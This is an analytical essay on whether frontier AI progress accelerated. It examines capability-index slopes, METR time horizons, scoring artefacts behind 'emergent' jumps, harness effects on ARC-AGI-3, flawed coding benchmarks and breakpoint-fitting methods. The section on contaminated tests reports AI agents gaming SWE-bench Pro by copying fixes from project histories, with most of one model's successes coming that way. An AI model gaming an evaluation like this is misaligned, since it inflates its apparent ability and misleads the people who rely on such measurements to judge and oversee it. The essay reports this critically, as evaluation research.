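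OpenAI, which was already ahead, didn't improve much. Its first GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, scored 126.0, practically the same as the original GPT-4, though it was cheaper to use. Training compute wasn't growing much either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 2.7 × 10²⁵, an increase of less than a third, compared with a nearly 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These are rough estimates from public information, and GPT-4's could be off by a factor of two or more, but no plausible error would explain the difference between the two increases.

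The scores fit best if GPT-4 arrived perhaps half a year early and the leading companies then spent a year releasing models of roughly its size. On this reading, the plateau was real but brief. The index doesn't show whether progress at the frontier stopped that year or continued at half its usual pace.

### The reports of a wall in November 2024

The idea of a plateau became front-page news only in November 2024, when Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the leading AI companies were getting diminishing returns from making their models bigger. Days earlier, The Information had reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Booth reviewed the evidence and the replies later that month. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a strong believer in scale, now said that the gains from bigger models had levelled off. The co-founders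 of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said much the same about extra computing power. Gary Marcus, who had been warning of a wall since 2022, concluded, "Now it seems like we are stuck". The year's releases also hinted at a plateau, since Anthropic and Google had updated their mid-sized models but not their largest, Claude Opus and Gemini Ultra.

Anthropic replied that it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws, the patterns that link a model's size and data to its performance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall". Both companies needed to raise so much money that they could not easily have said anything else. Booth points out that Sutskever had his own interest in the question, because his new company had less computing power than its rivals and stood to gain if size stopped mattering.

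Two researchers at Epoch, who weren't selling a model, gave more useful answers. Ege Erdil said that every tenfold increase in scale requires new innovations, so scaling alone might not be enough even if overall AI progress kept its pace. Jaime Sevilla had spoken to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and thought their expectations had been extremely high, with some expecting a system that could already write a PhD thesis. He also recalled that GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times the compute. Another hundredfold increase would take up to a million specialised chips, and the largest single cluster at the time, Elon Musk's in Memphis, had 100,000. By that standard, 19 months without a successor to GPT-4 was too short a wait to tell whether progress had stalled.

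The news reports were about training bigger models, which is one way of improving AI, but many readers took them to be about AI progress in general. By then the index had already risen above its flat stretch. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September, almost 7 points above the best score in June. In December the full o1 reached 142.7. Three days after o1's release, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 147.1 when it came out in April 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1 in January, and it scored 139.7. Obsolete notes that the day after the o3 announcement, the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg all carried headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing.

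OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5, a plan Altman announced in February 2025. It scored 137.6, which was 8 points above the latest GPT-4o and 2 points above the fitted line for models of its kind, so increasing model size still improved scores. But this very large model scored 5 points below o1, a smaller model that took longer on each answer and had been available for ten weeks. So the people who found Orion disappointing may well have been right by their own standards.

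### How the baseline sets the size of the surge

The flat year matters most for estimating the size of the later speedup. The recent rate is fairly well settled. Epoch AI measures 14 points a year since September 2024, and its December 2025 analysis, which used the extended index, gives 15.5 points a year from April 2024. The earlier rate varies widely depending on where the baseline window begins and ends.

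| Baseline window | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (March 2023 to February 2024) | 0.3 | 14 | over 40 times |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 3.0–3.3 | 14–15 | about 4.5 times |
| All record non-reasoning models (March 2023 to February 2025) | 6 | 14 | 2.3 times |
| Extended index (December 2021 to April 2024) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
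| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 (February 2024 to February 2025) | 11 | 14 | 1.3 times |
| Gopher to GPT-4 (December 2021 to March 2023) | 17 | 15.5 | 0.9 times |

The 6 and the 8.3 are slopes that Epoch fitted to many models. Each of the other baseline rates is calculated from the difference between just two models, so it depends heavily on the dates chosen. Starting from GPT-4, a peak, makes the earlier pace look slow, while starting from Claude 3 Opus, a trough, makes it look fast.

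A speedup of four and a half times is therefore hard to defend, even though it follows from real scores and starts at a date many people would choose, because GPT-4's early arrival makes the baseline look slow. The two fitted slopes are better because they draw on more models, but they measure different things. Epoch's non-reasoning series compares reasoning models with the kind they replaced. Its slope of 6 points a year averages an almost flat year with one in which models without reasoning training gained 11 points. The extended index compares the pace of the whole frontier with that of the years before, across all model types. That seems closer to what most people mean by a surge, and it gives a speedup factor of about 1.9, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

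The longer window has its own weakness because it relies on models from before 2023. Few benchmarks from that period connect to today's, and to include these models Epoch AI had to accept as few as three benchmark scores per model instead of its usual minimum of four. Gopher's estimate of 104, for example, has an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI warns that these earlier estimates are highly uncertain and asks readers to treat them with caution.

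That warning applies fully to the last row of the table, where the surge disappears. Replacing Gopher with GLaM, which Google published five days later, cuts the rate from 17 points a year to 13. Still, the row suggests that the frontier may have climbed about as fast in 2022 as in 2025, with a slow year in between, and the later data can't rule this out. In that case, the faster pace since 2024 would be partly a recovery. METR raised a similar concern about its baseline for Anthropic.

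Time horizons offer a partial check, since METR's series covers the whole period. Epoch AI found that they grew 36-fold in the 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They therefore doubled at almost the same rate in both steps, every 6.5 months in the first and every 6.2 in the second. However, a flat year followed by a fast one could produce the same average. These figures also use METR's older values, and its enlarged set of tasks later showed faster growth since 2023, so the two rates may not match after the revision.

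## How steady progress can look like a sudden jump

A chart can show a sudden jump even when AI systems improve at a constant pace. The cause may be the scoring rule, the length of the tasks, the range of difficulty a test covers, the software around the model, or faults in the test. Each of these leaves evidence, so readers can usually check whether one of them explains a particular jump.

### All-or-nothing scoring

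Before people argued about a surge over time, AI researchers had a similar argument about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. Bigger models usually came out later, so jumps like these would also appear on a chart of scores by date.

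Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule had produced most of the jumps. An exact-match rule gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Fully correct answers |
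|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount from each row to the next, but the share of fully correct answers rises by 5 points, then 9, 16 and 26.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. They kept the models' answers but scored them by counting errors instead of requiring an exact match. The jump became a smooth improvement. They also wrote more test questions, because a 100-question test is too small to detect a success rate of one in a thousand. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance. They admitted that the simple formula wrongly treats a model's accuracy on each digit as independent of the others, but it still gave curves of about the right shape. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, more than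 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit.

Later work has not settled the matter. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted exam results against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Scores on MMLU and another exam began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. This threshold remained under two finer measures that give partial credit, including the probability that the model assigned to the correct option.

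*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile some of these results by comparing series of models that differ only in their random starting values. As the models got bigger, some series jumped suddenly and others improved linearly. The probability of learning a skill can therefore change gradually even when a particular series acquires it abruptly. This evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained language models, because training many large models from scratch costs too much. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, on several continuous measures at once, but again in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

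All-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, but some jumps may be real. To find out, researchers can score the same answers again with partial credit. Even real jumps in single skills don't necessarily produce a surge at the frontier, because if they happen at different times, average performance still rises fairly smoothly.

### Long chains of steps

Similarly, a small gain in an agent's reliability at each step can take it from usually failing at a long job to usually succeeding. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The whole job then succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is about 37% if p is 99%, 61% if p is 99.5%, and 90% if p is 99.9%.

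The next table follows an invented agent whose error rate halves every year. The last column shows the number of steps it can complete half the time, calculated as ln(0.5) / ln(p), a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025).

| Year | Errors per step | 100-step jobs completed | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 17 |
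| 2 | 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 3 | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

Someone who gave this agent a 100-step job every year would see two years of failure and then a rapid breakthrough. But the number of steps the agent can complete doubles each year, which makes a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR usually plots time horizons this way, which removes most of the illusion if "steady" means that the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year.

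If "steady" instead means a constant gain in accuracy, steady progress can again look like a sudden jump. Suppose reliability per step rises by one point a year, from 95% to 99%. The number of steps then goes from 14 to 17, 23, 34 and 69, and the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart. A bend in METR's series could therefore come from progress that looks steady on a different scale, although accuracy can't keep rising by a point a year once it reaches 99%.

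Both calculations assume that steps succeed or fail independently and that an agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired English words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. At 99% reliability per step, a model should get through about 69 turns half the time, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, because models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own.

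Reasoning fixed this problem, which making the models bigger had not done. When Sinha and colleagues put many steps into a single turn, DeepSeek's V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while the company's reasoning model R1 managed over 100. Compounding exaggerates this difference, but part of the gain came from a change in the systems.

A constant failure rate fits METR's broader set of tasks better. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's results roughly match a fixed chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance on one day's work has a 25% chance on two days' work. The model is a little too optimistic about high reliability. It predicts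 an 80% time horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, but the ratio was about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a later version of the METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. For every AI model, the failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on, and Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, so the second hour looks much safer than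 the first, although the risk is constant within every task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curves can't separate these two explanations. Zhao then examines repeated attempts at the same task and finds no evidence that the failure rate declines. For five leading models in METR's older data, the attempts suggest that the rate rises. That conclusion relies on assumptions that Zhao can't verify from the data, and in the newer data it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks for which METR measured how long humans took.

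The formula p¹⁰⁰ is therefore useful for explaining why long jobs turn from failure to success so quickly, but not for predicting exact success rates. The uncertainty is largest for very reliable work. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Comparing jobs of different lengths is a better check. If compounding explains a jump, short jobs should pass their turning point before long ones, rather than all improving at the same time.

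### S-shaped benchmark curves

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of a test on which scores stay near zero and then rise sharply. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with a person. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, put the best model score at about 0.5% in its March 2026 launch paper. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

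Part of this rise comes from the S-shape that the ECI formula describes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives standard-harness scores for two earlier models, allowing a comparison of three generations from the same company.

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – | 1 to 249 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7 | 1 to 12 |
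| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 55 | 1.7 to 1 |

In percentage points, the second gain is over seven times as large as the first. On the logistic curve, the two gains are nearly equal, because each new model multiplied the odds by about 20. The comparison is rough, since the score isn't strictly a success rate and 0.4% is heavily rounded. Still, the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was a bigger advance than its predecessor.

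The S-shape is a weaker explanation for why the rise took only six months. If ARC-AGI-3 scores rose as steeply with ECI as scores on the first ARC-AGI did, going from 0.5% to 62.7% would take a gain of about 28 ECI points. The frontier normally gains about 7 points in six months. Either scores on the new test rise about four times as steeply, or models improved at these games much faster than they did in general.

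ARC Prize reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI models to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they could solve. A model can therefore go from almost no credit on a game to almost full credit with little in between, which would make steady progress look like a sudden jump in scores. ARC Prize nevertheless calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do. That may be right, but showing it would take similar jumps on tests where earlier models already had middling scores, because gradual progress would show up in those scores.

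### Changes of harness

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, and it scored 99.9%. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The second uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the earlier part of a long game when space runs out. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

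Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores come from different harnesses. Of the 92 points between them, 55 came from changing the model with the harness held fixed, and the other 37 came from changing the harness with the model held fixed.

In July, OpenAI had raised an older model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by retaining its reasoning and summarising older material. The standard harness had discarded the reasoning of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model in effect had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI had an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

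Whether such a gain counts as progress depends on when users got it. OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so the low scores understated the performance customers were getting. A chart that switched to the new harness in September would show a leap that month, although part of the improvement had reached users earlier. Running old models on the new harness and new models on the old one shows how much the models and the harness each contributed. Without that check, we can't use a series that mixes harnesses to tell when a surge happened.

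### Contaminated and faulty tests

Lovely cited the coding test SWE-bench Verified when he dropped his view that AI had stalled, but the test has problems that can distort a trend in either direction. Contamination, which occurs when models have seen a test's questions or answers in training, raises scores without any gain in ability. Tasks that reject correct answers hold scores down and can make progress appear to stop.

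OpenAI had helped create the benchmark but abandoned it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. According to the summary by Useful Machines, 59.4% of these had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If no model could solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, but this could easily be because scores were nearing that limit rather than because AI progress was slowing.

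OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% were unsolvable. Some hidden tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen, even though the task description did not mention them. By either estimate, a model could not legitimately get a perfect score.

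Models could also find the answers while taking the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, found that 63% of the successful solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 came from looking up the fix. When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

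If the number of broken tasks stayed constant, it would have little effect on how fast progress appears in the middle of the scale. Contamination is a bigger problem because it can grow. Later models are more likely to have trained on published solutions, and more capable agents are better at searching for them, so the newest scores may be the most inflated. An unexpectedly high score can be a warning sign. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, which is hard to reconcile with nearly a third of the tasks being broken.

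Most of the rise that changed Lovely's mind would remain even after a loss like the 14 points that Cursor found. New, unpublished tasks whose answers the models can't access would give a more accurate estimate of the gains.

### New benchmarks for skills that are about to improve

The choice of tests can exaggerate change even if every test is sound. Researchers have little use for a new benchmark that the best models already pass, or for one where scores are likely to stay at zero for ten years, so they look for tasks just out of reach. As a result, scores on many tests that become well known will start near zero and rise soon afterwards.

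If AI systems master one new skill every year, and researchers publish a test for each skill a few months before models acquire it, each test's chart will show a short flat stretch followed by a leap, even though overall progress stays at one skill a year. If researchers also publish more tests than they used to, people will see more leaps each year. ARC Prize says its benchmarks evolve in tandem with frontier AI, which is sensible for a test designer but makes the series a poor record of long-run pace.

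The best guard against this effect is to include tests on which scores did not rise. Wei and colleagues noted that BIG-Bench contained dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. The well-known jumps came from the same collection. An analyst who fixes the list of tests in advance and reports all of them will get a more representative picture than one who adds each test after scores on it have begun to rise.

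### When a threshold is real for the user

All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for many purposes. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program that almost runs may save no time. A finer scoring rule can smooth the curve without making the work more useful. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that what a metric means for mastery of a task matters as well as its mathematical form.

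If a job takes a person an hour, checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and a failed attempt means doing the job by hand, then the agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. At a 20% success rate it adds three minutes per job, and at 30% it saves three. A steady improvement from 20% to 30% is enough to move a sensible person from never using the agent to always using it.

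The threshold is much higher where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. On Ord's original assumptions of a constant failure rate and a seven-month doubling time, agents that can do a task half the time are about a year away from doing it 80% of the time and about four years away from 99%. At the 131-day doubling time that METR later found for models since 2023, the wait for 99% would be a little over two years. These delays are rough because the 99% horizons are so uncertain, but they show why agents can succeed at a task on benchmarks long before anyone would hand it over to them.

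They also help explain why people date the surge so differently. A writer who wants a rough draft, a programmer who checks every change and a company that wants a long job done unattended will each start to find AI useful at a different time, and all three can truthfully say that it suddenly started to work for them. If the systems themselves began improving faster around December 2025, their error rates should have started to fall faster then, including on tasks that agents could already do reliably and tasks that they still could not.

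## Testing for a jump or a change of slope

Any noisy series has steep and flat stretches, so a steep stretch on a chart doesn't show that the pace of AI progress changed. A fair test needs a rule for which models count, chosen before anyone has seen the result, and several rival curves, including one for steady progress. The analyst fits each curve to the earlier data and then checks how well it predicts the later data. This check matters because a curve with more adjustable parameters can always fit the earlier data at least as closely, even if the extra parameters describe nothing real.

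A close straight-line fit does little to prove that progress kept a single steady rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR got an R² of 0.98 when it fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of 15 frontier models. But a straight line also explains 97% of the variation (an R² of 0.97) in a noiseless series whose slope doubles halfway through.

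### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, developed a way to compare jumps in very different technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it took five, so the jump is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time excludes gains that were merely overdue. If a record stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once, the jump is zero.

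AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls the jump "robust" if a researcher also judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a real departure from it. AI Impacts starts a new trend only at the third point that suggests one, so it doesn't assume after a single jump that later progress will be faster.

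AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, applied the method to 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found 88 substantial jumps in 20 of the trends, but only ten events produced a large, robust jump, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general.

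Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a substantial jump. The Toronto network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the contest's previous trend, which was very short. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart.

The size of a jump in AI progress depends on the curve the analyst chooses for the earlier trend, as it does in historical cases such as ship size. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that fits warships of the period better.

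Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how a threshold can turn gradual improvement into a jump. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly that far. In 1919 a modified bomber made the crossing about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once.

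Grace also found that jumps and changes of slope tend to occur together. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance was rising by 0.41 degrees a year until it jumped in 1987, and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump in AI would be a reason to look for a steeper slope afterwards.

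### The size of the September 2024 jump

The best candidate for a jump in AI progress is the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ECI with 130.0 points from 20 June 2024, and o1-mini reached 136.6 on 12 September. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, that 6.6-point gain would have taken roughly 0.8 years. It took 0.23 years, so the jump put progress about 0.6 years ahead of the earlier trend.

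The estimated jump depends on the earlier rate of progress. It rises to 0.9 years at 6 points a year, the slope for models without reasoning training, and to two years at 3 points a year, the rate between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score of o1-mini is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which gives a jump of 0.1 to 0.8 years at an earlier rate of 8 points a year.

Epoch AI's December 2025 edition gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points and dates it to May 2024, which would shrink the jump to about 0.2 years. The later edition lists two versions of the model, one from May with 127.2 points and one from late September with 132.7. The earlier edition therefore seems to have paired the newer version's score with the older version's date, so 0.6 years is the better estimate.

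None of these values comes close to AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. To reach it, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 215, a gain of 85 points in one release. The frontier gained only about 58 points between the end of 2021 and June 2026. By historical standards, the first reasoning models were not a discontinuity. But AI Impacts chose its thresholds for technologies with decades or centuries of records, and they are a poor guide to whether a jump matters in a field that moves this fast. Anyone who used the models would notice more than nine months' progress in under three.

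Time horizons don't show the jump. In METR's older values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had a horizon of 18.7 minutes, and o1-preview, released 84 days later together with o1-mini, had one of 22.2 minutes. That is a quarter of a doubling, which takes about 53 days at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, so progress over that summer was slightly slower than usual. The METR data that Epoch AI published don't include o1-mini, and the intervals are wide, but the jump on the ECI still needs other evidence before it can be treated as a general leap in ability.

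### A bend in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested for a change of slope in the ECI scores of the 17 models that had set a new record since December 2021. It compared the fit of a single straight line with that of two lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and kept the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The same method found 40% faster growth in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

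Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The bend did better on both, by a ratio of 13.5 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and 5.7 on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of the 17 models, and the bend did better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This is decent evidence for a change of pace, but it is some way from conclusive, because the BIC result reversed in about one resample in five.

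The breakpoint date of 8 April is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The slope before it rests on only six of the 17 models, and four of those appeared within about three months in the winter of 2021–22, with scores from 104 to 119. The misdated Gemini model makes little difference, even though it raised the frontier in May 2024, close to the breakpoint. Refitting the curve with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its place still puts the bend in the spring of 2024, with slopes of about 8 and 16 points a year.

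The whole 90% interval for the breakpoint falls before the first reasoning models. If the bend came that early, reasoning models can't have started it. But Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so its fit allowed a change of slope but not a jump. If scores did jump, a continuous curve would start climbing too early in order to reach the higher scores after the jump. A breakpoint in April could therefore mean that progress sped up in April, or that it jumped and sped up in September. Telling these apart requires a fit that allows both a jump and a change of slope.

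### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which found an acceleration on three of four measures, compared eight curves, including one of this kind. The measures were the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, the newer version of the set of unusual machine-learning problems. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is the time in years since the first model, and the other letters are numbers that the computer adjusts.

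| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The pace never changed |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or one with a single breakpoint | The pace changed once, if at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
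| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises, more or less sharply depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The pace becomes infinite at a fixed date |

The time horizons were already expressed as logarithms, so a single line means that the horizons grow exponentially, and the exponential curve means that their growth rate also grows exponentially.

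Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that its choice of models didn't decide the outcome. The usual way keeps only models that beat every earlier one. Another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two give the frontier a value for every day, either by holding it level until the next record or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next. Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, and the straight-line version guards against that bias. All four ways led to the same main conclusions.

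Epoch AI tested how well each curve forecast later scores. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch AI measured errors over several periods but decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on the next six months, which is long enough to count as a forecast and short enough to leave later scores to test it against. It also checked how often a curve's lead over the others depended on a single model or a short run of days.

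On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the single line predicted worse than curves that allowed for a speedup. The reasoning split, with both a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, predicted best across the three, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than for any particular form of speedup.

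The reasoning split also had an advantage because it uses a label for each model, whereas the other curves use only dates and scores. People chose the labels with hindsight, and a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that a new kind of model was about to appear. The labels also don't isolate reasoning as the cause. Epoch AI points out that developers made several related changes within the same few months, so the split may reflect any of them.

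The exception was WeirdML V2, which a single line predicted best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent training hasn't focused on. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of task developers trained for. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which is too little to estimate a slope precisely. Suppose four records, evenly spaced over a year, scatter around their true trend by about 2 points. The estimated slope could then easily be off by 5 points a year in either direction. If the true rate doubled from 7 to 14 points a year, an analyst might well see no change. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration, and it doesn't prove that progress on such tasks was steady.

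The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which developers have worked hardest to improve. They also share too many models to count as three separate experiments. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### How much was a jump and how much a new slope

An update that Epoch AI published in September 2026 gives enough detail to separate a jump from a change of slope. Record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. On 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The jump is the 4.7-point gap between them, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year.

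If both lines are extended backwards, they meet in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. This supports the suspicion about the April breakpoint, because a jump and a steeper slope in September can look like a gentler bend in the spring if the curve isn't allowed to jump. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because ordinary models had already ended the flat stretch before September.

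The steeper slope soon mattered more than the jump. By June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older line would have reached about 144 if it had continued. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point lead, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. This comparison assumes that non-reasoning models would have kept improving at their old pace, which nobody can check because Epoch AI counts every new model after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

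### How the window moves METR's doubling time

METR's time horizons also appear to grow faster when measured from a later start date. METR published all three rates in its January 2026 update.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | From one hour, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 294 hours |

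*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 95% intervals for the first two, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days. The intervals don't quite overlap, so the difference is probably not noise. The comparison also understates any change of pace, because the 2019 to 2025 window includes the faster recent years. A before-and-after comparison would need time windows that don't overlap.

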